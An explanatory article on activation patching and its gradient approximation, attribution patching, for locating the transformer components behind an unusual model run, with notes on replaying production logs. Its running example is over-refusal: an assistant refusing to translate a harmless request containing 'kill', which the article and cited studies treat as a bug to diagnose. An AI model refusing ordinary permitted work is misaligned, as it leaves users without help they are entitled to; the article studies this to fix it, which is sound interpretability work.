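# Comparing AI runs at scale with gradient approximations to activation patching

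## What does it mean to compare an unusual run with a normal one inside the model?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a trained network does in terms of its internal calculations. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. A related method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate this change without rerunning the model for every copy, which takes much less computation.

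Both techniques are useful when a deployed language model does something odd, such as refusing a harmless request. The developer has a log of the odd run (the incident run) and can usually find or write a similar input on which the model behaves normally. The run on that input is the reference run. The developer wants to know where inside the model the two computations began to differ.

### The parts of a transformer

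Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This calculation, from input to output, is called a forward pass.

The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer then adds to that vector, and researchers call the running total at a token position the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers per position and passes through 32 layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. Because all the contributions are added together, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without changing those of neighbouring heads.

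Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, scaled by a constant, which gives a score sⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

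wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and another matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. No position can draw on later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token there.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂, which gives W₂ · f(W₁ · x). The outputs of f are the activations of the layer's neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Before the heads and the MLP receive the stream, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size, so the effect of any one contribution depends on how large the rest of the stream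 is. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final position's vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Here, a component is any of these parts whose output an experimenter can replace. Researchers also patch sparse-autoencoder latents, which are directions in activation space that an auxiliary network has learned. These directions often match a recognisable concept.

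The last piece of background is the gradient of an output number m with respect to an activation. For each number in the activation, the gradient gives how fast m would change if that number moved a little and the model's other inputs stayed fixed. One backward pass through the network computes these rates for all activations. Because the gradient only describes the effect of small changes, it can be zero even when a larger change to the activation would change m a lot.

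### Why this, rather than the usual?

Suppose a user types "Translate into French: How do I kill a Python process?" and the assistant replies "I can't help with that." If the user replaces "kill" with "stop", it writes "Comment arrêter un processus Python ?" This example is invented, but the behaviour is common enough to have a name, over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) lists a request to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" among the prompts that trigger it.

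A complete answer to "why did the model refuse?" would cover most of the model, including how it processed English, how it applied the chat format, and the effects of its safety training. All of these were equally part of the run with "stop". Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, reviews a long argument in philosophy that people who ask "why P?" nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", and he separates two versions of the question. In the first, Q is a hypothetical outcome that the questioner expected. In the second, Q really happened on a different occasion, and the question is why an algorithm gave different outputs on the two occasions. Comparing an incident run with a reference run is a case of the second version.

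Miller takes the standard for a good answer from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose Difference Condition requires a causal difference, meaning a cause of P with no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. When a barn burns down, a dropped cigarette meets this condition but oxygen does not, because the barns that did not burn also had oxygen.

We can find the differences between two logged runs by subtracting one from the other. The hard part is determining which of those differences are causal.

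### A difference is not yet a cause

Many activations differ between the "kill" and "stop" runs, and most of the differences have nothing to do with refusing. Some heads and neurons help pick the French verb, *tuer* or *arrêter*. Others respond to how common the word is or what usually follows it. A component can differ sharply between the runs without changing the output. Later layers may not use what it adds, another component may cancel it, or it may raise the logits of "I can't" and "Comment" equally.

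*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision model that counts objects. In the final layer, a simple classifier can read the count from the activations at the object positions with high accuracy, but replacing those activations no longer changes the model's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier recovers little, yet replacing the activations flips the prediction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) similarly warn in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that an earlier method used in their work at OpenAI risked missing the latents that mattered, because it shortlisted those whose activations differed most between two models.

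A difference between runs can even have the opposite effect from the one suspected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a small model at a stage of training where it does worse than chance at picking the right name to finish a sentence. It tests whether the errors are caused by a direction in the residual stream that encodes "this name has already appeared", which a linear classifier can decode. If the direction caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, then to 0.230 when the experimenters removed four times as much.

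*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to explain what goes wrong, with refusal as its example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that is an association. It is equally consistent with the layer driving refusal and with an earlier layer encoding another concept that affects both the activations and refusal. More observations of the same kind can't distinguish between these hypotheses, so someone has to change the activation and see what happens.

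### Activation patching, step by step

In the translation example the procedure goes like this.

1. Run the model on the "stop" prompt and save its activations. This is the source run, because it supplies the replacement value.
2. Run the model on the "kill" prompt and record how strongly it leans towards refusing. This is the base run.
3. Run the "kill" prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, say one attention head at the last token, overwrite its output with the saved value from the "stop" run. Let the model compute everything after that point afresh.
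4. Compare the lean towards refusal in steps 2 and 3.

The lean towards refusal needs a number, the metric. A reasonable one is the logit of "I", which opens the refusal, minus the logit of "Comment", which opens the translation. Writing m for the metric and aₙ for the activation of component n:

effect(n) = m(base run with aₙ set to its source value) − m(base run)

If the metric is +4 in the "kill" run and −6 in the "stop" run, and patching the head lowers the "kill" run to +1, the effect is −3. The total gap is −10, so patching this head alone moves the metric 30 per cent of the way back to its normal value.

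The experimenter then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next component, but can skip positions before "kill" or "stop". The two prompts are identical up to that word, and activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the skipped activations are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a full sweep on GPT-2 Small. One prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In the other, Mary gives the bag, so the correct next word is "John". Nanda patched the entire residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, patching has an effect only at the position of the second subject, and around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the final token. The sweep shows where the model holds the information that determines which name is correct, and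 at which layers that information moves. It doesn't show what the model computes with that information, or how it predicts a name rather than some other kind of word, because the correct next word is a name in both prompts.

### The two directions

Either run can be the base. We can patch activations from the reference run into the "kill" run to find which ones remove the refusal. We can also patch activations from the "kill" run into the reference run to find which ones make the model refuse a request it would otherwise have fulfilled. The two directions can return different lists of components, a point that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call underrated in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

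Their explanation uses logic gates. In an OR gate, two heads might both respond to "kill", and either one can trigger a refusal. Replacing either head's value in the incident run with its normal value doesn't remove the refusal, because the other head still triggers it, so both heads look irrelevant. In the opposite direction, putting either head's incident value into the "stop" run causes a refusal, so the sweep finds both. In an AND gate, a refusal requires both heads. Resetting either one removes the refusal from the incident run, but adding only one head's incident value to the "stop" run does not cause one.

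Heimersheim and Nanda call patching clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising" and patching corrupted activations into a clean run "noising". These names don't suit incidents well, because which run counts as clean depends on whether one is explaining the refusal or the translation. The terms "base" and "source" avoid this problem.

Real models contain something like the either-head circuit. In some, a backup head does little until another head stops working, then takes over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the original head's measured effect was less than a third of its true effect. They also warn against reading too much into a successful patch late in the network. A component in layer 20 of the source run already reflects the results of layers 1 to 19 of that run, so if patching it restores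 the translation, the decisive step may have happened in any earlier layer.

Maskey and colleagues ran nearly the experiment described above on the open-weight model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They copied single head outputs at the last token from prompts that the model answered into prompts that it wrongly refused, and checked whether the refusal went away. The three strongest heads each flipped 3 of 49 cases. Maskey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is spread over many late heads, though they call the result only indicative. They may well be right, but the results would look much the same if a few heads were each sufficient to cause a refusal, because replacing one would leave the others in place. A yes-or-no test of refusal also doesn't measure partial contributions, such as a head that accounts for 30 per cent of the effect.

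### The metric is part of the question

Many components usually contribute a little each, and a pass/fail metric either misses them or attributes the whole effect to whichever one happened to push the output past the threshold. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer metrics that vary continuously and roughly in proportion to the logits, and their first choice is the logit difference. The logit difference equals the difference in log-probability, because the softmax denominators cancel, and it ignores components that raise both answers' logits equally. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applies a version of this metric to refusals, comparing the most probable refusal token with the most probable compliance token and dividing by the total gap between the runs.

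Probability is a worse metric than the logit difference, although it looks more natural. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide a component's effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found a case of this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 Small works against the correct name in sentences like the one about the bag. In the base run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 cut-off for counting a head as important, so the probability metric missed it, while the logit difference detected it. In the translation example, the probability metric would similarly miss a component that suppresses refusals if refusal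 already had a probability near zero in the reference run.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to flatten all its predictions, which pulls the difference towards zero. In the worked example, this damage would move the difference from +4 to 0, which would look like 40 per cent of a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits, since a patch that lowers the logit for "I" without raising the one for "Comment" is suspect. A metric based on the first token also misses any refusal that opens politely and declines in the second sentence. For those refusals, the log-probabilities of whole continuations are safer.

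The results also depend on how the second input is made. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle layers look two to five times as important as word swaps did. They tentatively suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism being studied. With noise, heads that normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. They recommend word swaps where possible, but the choice of word also affects the results. Changing the second mention of the subject missed most of the heads that copy the answer into place, while changing the two earlier names found all three with almost every method.

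An activation patching result is strong evidence, but it is specific to a pair of inputs, a direction and a metric. According to Joshi and colleagues, the most it can show is that intervening at this spot changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that the refusal mechanism has been found.

### One forward pass at a time

Patching needs a separate forward pass for each component at each token position, for each pair of runs, and patching in both directions doubles the total. Extra metrics add almost no compute, since one patched run can supply all of them. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 1,200 attention heads. Nanda calculates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes for a single pair in one direction, not counting neurons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with an autoencoder of two million latents, and they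 reject running one pass per latent because it would take too much compute. A developer with one alarming incident might patch whole layers first and then look more closely at whatever stood out. Patching single heads and latents is infeasible for thousands of flagged runs.

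## How can one backward pass stand in for thousands of patched runs?

Attribution patching avoids running the model again for each component. It measures how sensitive the metric is to each activation in the base run, then multiplies that sensitivity by the change the patch would have made to the activation.

### The linear estimate

Take a component whose activation is a single number, and hold the base prompt fixed, so that the metric is a function m(a) of that number alone. Call the base value a₀ and the source value a₁. The true effect of the patch is m(a₁) − m(a₀). Taylor's theorem, a standard result of calculus, rewrites the first of these terms using only the slope at a₀ and a remainder:

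m(a₁) = m(a₀) + (a₁ − a₀) · m′(a₀) + ½ (a₁ − a₀)² · m″(ξ)

Here m′ is the slope, m″ is the curvature (how fast the slope itself changes), and ξ is some value between a₀ and a₁. Subtracting m(a₀) from both sides and dropping the remainder gives the attribution patching estimate:

estimated effect = (a₁ − a₀) · m′(a₀)

On a graph of the metric against the activation, the gradient approximation follows the tangent at the base value instead of the curve. The error is the gap between the two at the patched value. It grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance the patch moves the activation, so doubling that distance quadruples the error if the curvature stays the same.

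Most activations are vectors, with one slope for each entry. The estimate multiplies each entry's change by its slope and adds up the products:

estimated effect(n) = (source activation of n − base activation of n) · (gradient of m at the base activation of n)

The estimate is now the dot product of the gradient and the difference in activation between the two runs. In the translation example, a head that only helps choose between *tuer* and *arrêter* has different activations in the two runs, but the gradient in the direction of that difference is close to zero, so the estimate is too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that ranking by gradient alone finds the directions that could most strongly produce a completion, whether or not they were active in the run. Multiplying by the difference in activation keeps the ones that were active.

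### Why all components can share the pass

A backward pass starts at the metric and works towards the input. It first calculates the metric's gradient, or rate of change, with respect to the last layer's output. It then multiplies this by the rate at which that output changes with the layer's input. By the chain rule, the product is the metric's gradient with respect to that input, which is the previous layer's output. The calculation repeats until it reaches the embeddings. Each step uses the gradient from the step before, so a single pass produces the gradient for every activation along the way.

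Developers run backward passes billions of times in training to get the gradients for the model's weights. Attribution patching keeps the activation gradients, which training software normally throws away.

The components can share one backward pass because all the gradients are taken on the same unmodified base run, whereas each patched run changes the computation at a different place. The full procedure has four steps.

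1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt, save its activations and calculate the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric through the base run and save the gradient for every activation.
4. For every component, subtract the base activation from the source activation, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the results.

The last step takes little compute because it is only arithmetic on saved numbers. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes roughly as much compute as four forward passes. By his count, that is 30,000 times less than patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. He admits that this comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch each head at all positions together, then test individual positions only for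 the heads that mattered. The gap is much larger for smaller components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a 1,024-token prompt.

Patching in the opposite direction requires a second backward pass, through the other run, but can reuse the saved activations. A second metric also needs its own backward pass, whereas in activation patching it adds almost no computation.

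The approximation doesn't work with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular metric that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers often use it to compare a patched model's predictions with the original ones. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the divergence is zero before anything is patched and can never be negative. The base run is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every component gets an estimate of zero.

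### A model with two components

Suppose components A and B each add one number to a running total s, as heads do to the residual stream, and later layers turn the total into a lean towards refusal:

m = s + 0.1s²

In the incident run, A adds 2 and B adds 1, so s is 3 and m is 3.9. In the reference run, A adds 1 and B adds −3, so s is −2 and m is −1.6. The slope of the metric is 1 + 0.2s, which is 1.6 in the incident run. This slope applies to both components because both add directly to s.

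With the incident run as base, the results are:

| Component | Base value → source value | Metric after the patch | True effect | Estimated effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 1 | 2.4 | −1.5 | −1 × 1.6 = −1.6 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 → −3 | −0.9 | −4.8 | −4 × 1.6 = −6.4 | −1.6 |

The estimates correctly rank B first, but A's estimate is off by 7 per cent and B's by a third. B moves four times as far as A on the same curve, so its absolute error is sixteen times as large.

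If we make the reference run the base instead, the slope is 0.6. The estimated effect of moving B from −3 to 1 is then 2.4, but the true effect is 4.0, so the method now underestimates B's effect instead of overestimating it. If the curve were flat at the reference run, the estimate would be zero however far B moved, and saturated attention causes this kind of error.

The two estimates in the table add up to −8.0, which is also the estimate for patching A and B together. Nanda considers this additivity one of the method's main attractions, since the scores for single heads at single positions can be summed into a score for a layer. The sum is only valid within a layer, because a head in layer 7 acts partly through the heads in layer 8, and adding the scores of both layers counts that influence twice.

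True effects don't add up in this way. The separate effects of A and B sum to −6.3, but patching both changes the metric by −5.5, because the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

### From pruning to interpretability

The formula comes from work on making networks smaller. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to delete the least useful feature maps from image-recognition networks. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces from an image. To rank the maps exactly, they would have had to remove each one in turn and measure the change in the network's loss, the error score that training minimises. One such network, VGG-16, has 4,224 maps, and each removal requires another evaluation on the training data.

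They used the first-order Taylor expansion instead. It estimates that setting an activation h to zero changes the loss by about −h times the gradient, and this estimate is attribution patching with a source value of zero. They ignored the remainder, mainly because it took a lot of computation to calculate. Figurnov and colleagues independently arrived at a similar score. The general idea goes back at least to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, though that method used the second-order term.

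Nanda worked on attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after his colleague Chris Olah suggested looking at gradients. He added a second run to supply replacement activations, instead of setting them to zero. A component often never outputs zero in practice, and zeroing it removes everything it contributes. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the prompt changes only what depends on that word, so the test is more specific and the change in activations is usually smaller.

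### Scoring the connections

A component's score doesn't show which later components use its output, so researchers score the connections between components, called edges. The input to a head in layer 20 is a sum with one term from each earlier component, and each term is an edge. Patching an edge changes what one later component receives from one earlier component and leaves the other components' inputs unchanged.

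Syed and colleagues use this in edge attribution patching, which builds on a version in Nanda's write-up. For an earlier component A and a later component B:

estimated effect(A → B) = (source output of A − base output of A) · (gradient of m with respect to B's input)

Nanda suggests imagining that B reads from its own copy of the residual stream. The gradient with respect to that copy includes only effects on the metric that pass through B. B's input is a sum, so adding 0.01 to any one term has the same effect as adding 0.01 to the total. All edges into B therefore share one gradient, and a single backward pass is still enough.

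Attribution patching saves more computation when scoring connections between heads than when scoring single components. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, 25 in each of 48 layers, which makes 705,000 pairs of heads in different layers. Treating the later head's query, key and value as separate inputs triples this to about 2.1 million connections. Activation patching would need a forward pass for each connection, and more passes to separate token positions, while attribution patching can calculate all the scores with matrix multiplications.

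Nanda's edge scores recovered part of a known circuit in GPT-2 Small for the sentence in which John or Mary gives away the bag. Head 8.6 receives its relevant input through its value vector from three earlier heads that respond to repeated words. It then alters the queries of later heads that copy a name to the output. Scores for the individual heads would have shown that all of them matter, but not which heads feed into which.

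Syed and colleagues wanted to automate circuit discovery, the search for the small part of a network that performs a task. They scored every edge on many prompt pairs, averaged the absolute scores, and kept the k edges with the highest averages. On two of three tasks, their method did better than ACDC, an earlier automated method based on activation patching, at matching circuits that researchers had mapped by hand. It did so even though its scores for individual edges agreed only loosely with activation patching.

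### Scoring sparse-autoencoder latents

A sparse autoencoder is normally not part of the model it describes, so the backward pass produces no gradients for its latents. We can compute them from the gradient g, which the backward pass does produce, for the activation vector a that the autoencoder was trained on. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ in the same space as a, and a · dᵢ measures how far the activation points that way. Moving the activation a small step along dᵢ changes the metric by the length of the step times g · dᵢ, so g · dᵢ is the gradient for the latent.

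Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the log-loss of a whole completion, which is minus its log-probability, as the metric. For the source value they take the average activation ā over a large set of prompts. At token t of the prompt, the estimated change in loss is:

δ(i, t) = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

If the projected gradient is −0.5, the latent's projection is 3.0 and its average is 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. Resetting the latent to its average at this token would raise the loss by an estimated 1.4, cutting the completion's probability to about a quarter of its original value. Scoring two million latents takes one backward pass and then two million pairs of dot products.

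The formula has no reference run, so the comparison comes from scoring two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and subtracting the second set of scores from the first. The prompt's activations are identical in both cases because they can't depend on later tokens, so only the gradients differ. This is equivalent to using the difference in log-probability between the two completions as the metric.

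This version ignores the autoencoder's encoder, which determines which latents are active, and treats each latent as a plain direction. Two latents with nearly parallel directions will therefore get nearly the same score, even if the autoencoder would have activated only one of them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the latents themselves and adds an error term, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, as a further component. Without this term, the method would miss anything the model does outside the latents. When there is no second input for comparison, the method sets the source value to zero, as in pruning.

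### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts has quirks unrelated to the behaviour. "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and Nanda found that a fixed bias towards "John" in GPT-2 Small accounted for about 1 point of a total logit difference of 3. If we also run the pair with the names swapped, the bias cancels. A developer investigating over-refusal could likewise add pairs about shooting a photo or killing the lights, and average each component's score over all the pairs. Each pair needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

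Averaging can also cancel real effects. If a head has an effect of +2 on one pair and −2 on another, its average effect is zero, although it matters in both. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which is zero for this head. But they estimate the contribution by averaging the absolute values of the estimated effects on each pair, which gives 2. They do this because errors in the estimates might make positive and negative values cancel when the true effects would not.

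Taking absolute values first can only raise a component's score. Some components will sometimes rank too high as a result, but verification with activation patching removes those. Accepting these false positives is sensible because a component that wrongly scores near zero never reaches verification.

Averaging absolute values loses the sign, which shows whether a component pushes towards refusal or away from it. Random error also stops averaging out. If a component has no effect but its estimates vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the ordinary average over 100 pairs will typically be within about 0.03 of zero, while the average absolute value will be about 0.24. Absolute values were useful in pruning because, as Molchanov and colleagues note, the signed term averages out to zero after enough training, while its absolute value still reflects how sensitive the loss is to the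 feature map. For incident work I would keep both averages, since they come from the same scores.

Any way of averaging scores across prompts makes a component that matters on only one prompt look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues saw a few of these, such as components that respond to one particular name. If the incident was a one-off, its scores need to be checked separately.

### Where Nanda expects it to work

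Nanda expects the estimate to be good for small components, such as a single head or neuron, and bad for large ones, such as the entire residual stream. His tests on GPT-2 Small mostly confirmed this. The estimates were bad for the residual stream and the first MLP, but good for the outputs of the other layers and for heads and their queries, keys and values.

Patch size matters partly because the error grows with the square of the distance, and partly because the normalisation step before each layer makes a patch's effect depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream. One head is usually a small part of the total, but replacing the whole stream changes everything the step normalises. Nanda was surprised to find that this makes the estimate inaccurate even near the last layer, where he had expected it to be almost perfect.

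A large activation also carries many pieces of information, and the model's output may depend on several of them together. Activation patching replaces them all, so it measures their combined effect. The linear estimate treats each piece as if the others had kept their base values, so it misses any effect that depends on the combination.

The estimate fails at the first MLP for a different reason. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to work mostly as an extension of the embedding, the table that assigns a vector to each token. There are about 50,000 tokens and none in between, so there is no reason for the model's output to change smoothly as the vector for "kill" moves towards the vector for "stop". More generally, Nanda trusts the estimate less when more nonlinear layers separate the component from the metric. He is also wary of using it on circuits that depend on a few MLPs, or on an attention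 weight that jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

He calls these guesses "wild speculations, with some limited empirical backing", and presents the method as a way to choose what to test with ordinary activation patching. The method's weakness with large components matters less for this purpose, because there are few of them to patch. In GPT-2 XL, patching the whole residual stream at each of 48 layers and 100 positions takes 4,800 forward passes, while patching each attention head at each position takes 120,000. Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend using ordinary activation patching for whole layers if there is enough compute, and keeping the gradient method for heads and neurons.

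One of Nanda's errors was even helpful. When a backup head takes over from a patched one, the true effect of the patch can be close to zero. The backup's response is strongly nonlinear, so a linear estimate will probably miss the cancellation and give the patched head a large score, possibly with the wrong sign. A reviewer who then checked that head with activation patching alone would see almost no effect and might wrongly dismiss it.

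## What would it take to run the comparison over production logs?

Attribution patching needs activations from two runs and gradients from one of them, and a production log normally contains neither. The software standard OpenTelemetry defines a common format for logging calls to language models. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a record consists of the text of the user's messages, the model's tool calls (requests to run outside software, such as a weather lookup) and the tools' results. Recording the system prompt and the model's replies is optional. With that option on, the sample record in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* contains the system prompt, the user's request, the reply and the reason the model stopped writing.

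### Replaying the run

A developer who still has the model's weights can recover the activations from the logged text. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so one forward pass over the whole transcript, including the model's replies, recomputes all of them. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model receives the logged token at every step, even if it would now pick a different one. The model originally drew each token at random from its predicted probabilities, but the replay doesn't need to repeat the draws because the log already contains their outcomes.

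Serving software, which generates the replies that users see, discards activations and doesn't compute gradients, so developers usually replay the run in separate research code with gradients switched on. They first need to rebuild the exact token sequence, including the chat template (the hidden markers that separate system prompt, user and assistant) and any tool descriptions or reasoning missing from the log. Even the complete text may not be enough to recover the tokens, because the model might have written "unable" as "un" followed by "able", while the tokeniser turns the same word into a single token. Logging the token IDs alongside the text avoids this problem.

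A customer who reaches the model only through an API can't run this comparison, because the API returns text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, but no activations or gradients. The customer can still edit the prompt and watch how the replies change, but this only shows which words trigger the behaviour, not which components are responsible. Replaying the log through another model with open weights would only explain that model. The method is available to the provider, to anyone who runs an open-weight model, and to outside investigators if the provider gives them access to the model's internals.

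### What can break the replay

The comparison needs the same weights that produced the incident. If the provider has since updated the model, someone must have kept the old version, including any fine-tuning and the number format it ran in. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models fail benchmark questions, reports that logits differ by up to about 0.5 between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model.

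A missing system prompt can affect a replay more than its length suggests. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned small models to show 12 behaviours, such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests. They then copied the stored keys and values of earlier tokens from the fine-tuned model into the original one, extending the copied stretch one token at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the system prompt alone largely transferred several behaviours, and copying the user's message as well mostly added little. The behaviour often increased sharply again when they copied the template tokens just before the reply. The system prompt and template tokens were identical in every training example, which may be why they carried the behaviour. If a production model acquired its behaviours in the same way, a replay with an approximate system prompt could lose the one under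 investigation.

Even with the correct weights and tokens, repeating a run may not produce the same numbers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same values in a different order can change the last digits. Simon Willison quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines that attributes most of the variation in served models' results to server load. The load determines how many requests the server processes together, which changes the calculation slightly, so even the original serving system may not reproduce a run exactly.

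Developers have studied this problem because it also disrupts reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another computes gradients on it. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights and tokens through vLLM, a common serving program, and the research library Hugging Face Transformers. The two programs' log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in 0.003 per cent of comparisons for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the figure was 9.87 per cent, and the largest difference was 10.47.

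A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The choice is all-or-nothing, so a rounding error can send a token to a different expert and change the computation that follows. In the model that Yu and colleagues tested, the two programs picked different experts in an average of 3.69 out of 24 layers, and they picked the same experts in every layer at only 8.0 per cent of positions.

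Yu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to about 12 million tokens the models had produced. In the mixture-of-experts model, the log-odds differed by more than 1 for 1.13 per cent of tokens, against 0.028 per cent in the dense model. A difference of 1 would move a token from a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent. At those rates, the mixture-of-experts model would produce about 23 such tokens in a 2,000-token reply, and the dense model would produce about one in every two replies of that length. If an incident depended on one of these tokens, the replay might make the normal behaviour more likely instead.

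One remedy is to record which experts each token used at serving time and force the same choices in the replay. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this during training, which allowed learning rates that had been unstable before. Reducing the remaining mismatch still required more precise arithmetic.

It is unclear how much replaying the routing choices helps. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) found that about 10 per cent of routers chose different experts in the two programs, and it treats routing as the main reason why MoE models have a larger mismatch than dense ones. But in *Relax* (2026), a paper on a training system, replaying the choices reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by only about 38 per cent. Yu and colleagues found that even at positions where all the experts matched, the spread of errors was three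 times that of the dense model. Different routing at earlier tokens might explain this, but only 0.25 per cent of tokens had no disagreement in their history, too few to test the explanation.

The serving system must log the expert choices during the run, because they can't be reliably reconstructed later. If a model picks 8 experts in each of 48 layers, storing each choice in one byte takes 384 bytes per token, or under 5 megabytes for a 12,000-token transcript. A reference run written after the incident has no recorded choices, but sending it through the serving system first would supply them, so that both replays follow the same procedure.

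The simplest test of a replay is to log the probability of each sampled token and compare it with the replayed value. ZAYA1's developers used plots of this comparison as their main diagnostic. For an incident review, the replayed model should still give the odd behaviour a clearly higher probability than the alternative, even if the match isn't perfect. Tan and colleagues only analyse cases where the wrong token's logit is more than 1 above its alternative's, partly to avoid numerical error.

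### Finding a run to compare with

The most controlled reference run is an edited copy of the incident run, such as the translation request with "stop" in place of "kill". The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. All differences in activation then come from the edit. But someone has to find an edit that removes the behaviour and leaves the rest of the request intact, and Tan and colleagues note that such pairs are often hard to build for real failures. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the components that start a citation, and it patches only examples that share one template and in which the two runs clearly favour opposite tokens. This reduces noise but limits the results to the tidiest cases.

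Edited copies are particularly awkward for agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps. If someone changes the user's request at the start of a 30-step transcript, the later tool calls and results still respond to the original request, so keeping them makes the conversation incoherent. Letting the model continue freely from the edit solves this, but then positions in the two runs no longer match. An edit shortly before the odd step causes fewer problems.

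The developer can avoid editing by using an ordinary run from the log as the reference. The log has plenty of these, but position 40 might hold a French verb in one run and a comma in the other, so the difference between their activations at that position means little. A common solution is to average each component's activation over all the tokens of many ordinary runs, and use that average as the source value at every position of the incident run. The developer can then average the scores over positions too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that this suits sparse-autoencoder latents, because the same latents are available at every token and in every prompt. It suits keys and queries less well, because they help distinguish between positions. A few positions, such as the final token of the prompt, have natural counterparts that the developer can compare directly.

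The drawback is that two unrelated runs differ in almost everything. If the reference runs are about cooking, components that detect programming questions may score highly in the translation example, even though the model also answers programming questions normally. The gradient removes differences that don't affect the metric, but it doesn't separate abnormal differences from normal ones among the rest. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on two unrelated 13-token snippets of text and found it only somewhat less effective than on carefully matched pairs. The estimates can therefore still pick out the components with large true effects, but those effects may come from ordinary differences between the runs rather than the behavior under review.

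The third option keeps the prompt and compares two completions, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do. The log already contains the unusual completion. If the behaviour is rare, sampling the same prompt again will usually produce a normal one soon, without any editing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions sampled from the model itself, because the aim is to find what caused the model's behaviour, not what could make it produce text from elsewhere. This option fails if the model misbehaves every time, because there is no normal completion to sample.

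Comparing two completions of the same prompt also can't show what was unusual about the prompt. If one is a refusal and the other a translation, nothing inside the model differs before the first token that diverges, and a random draw decided which completion the user received. The scores can help explain why a refusal had, say, a 3 per cent chance, but nothing else inside the model explains why it happened that time.

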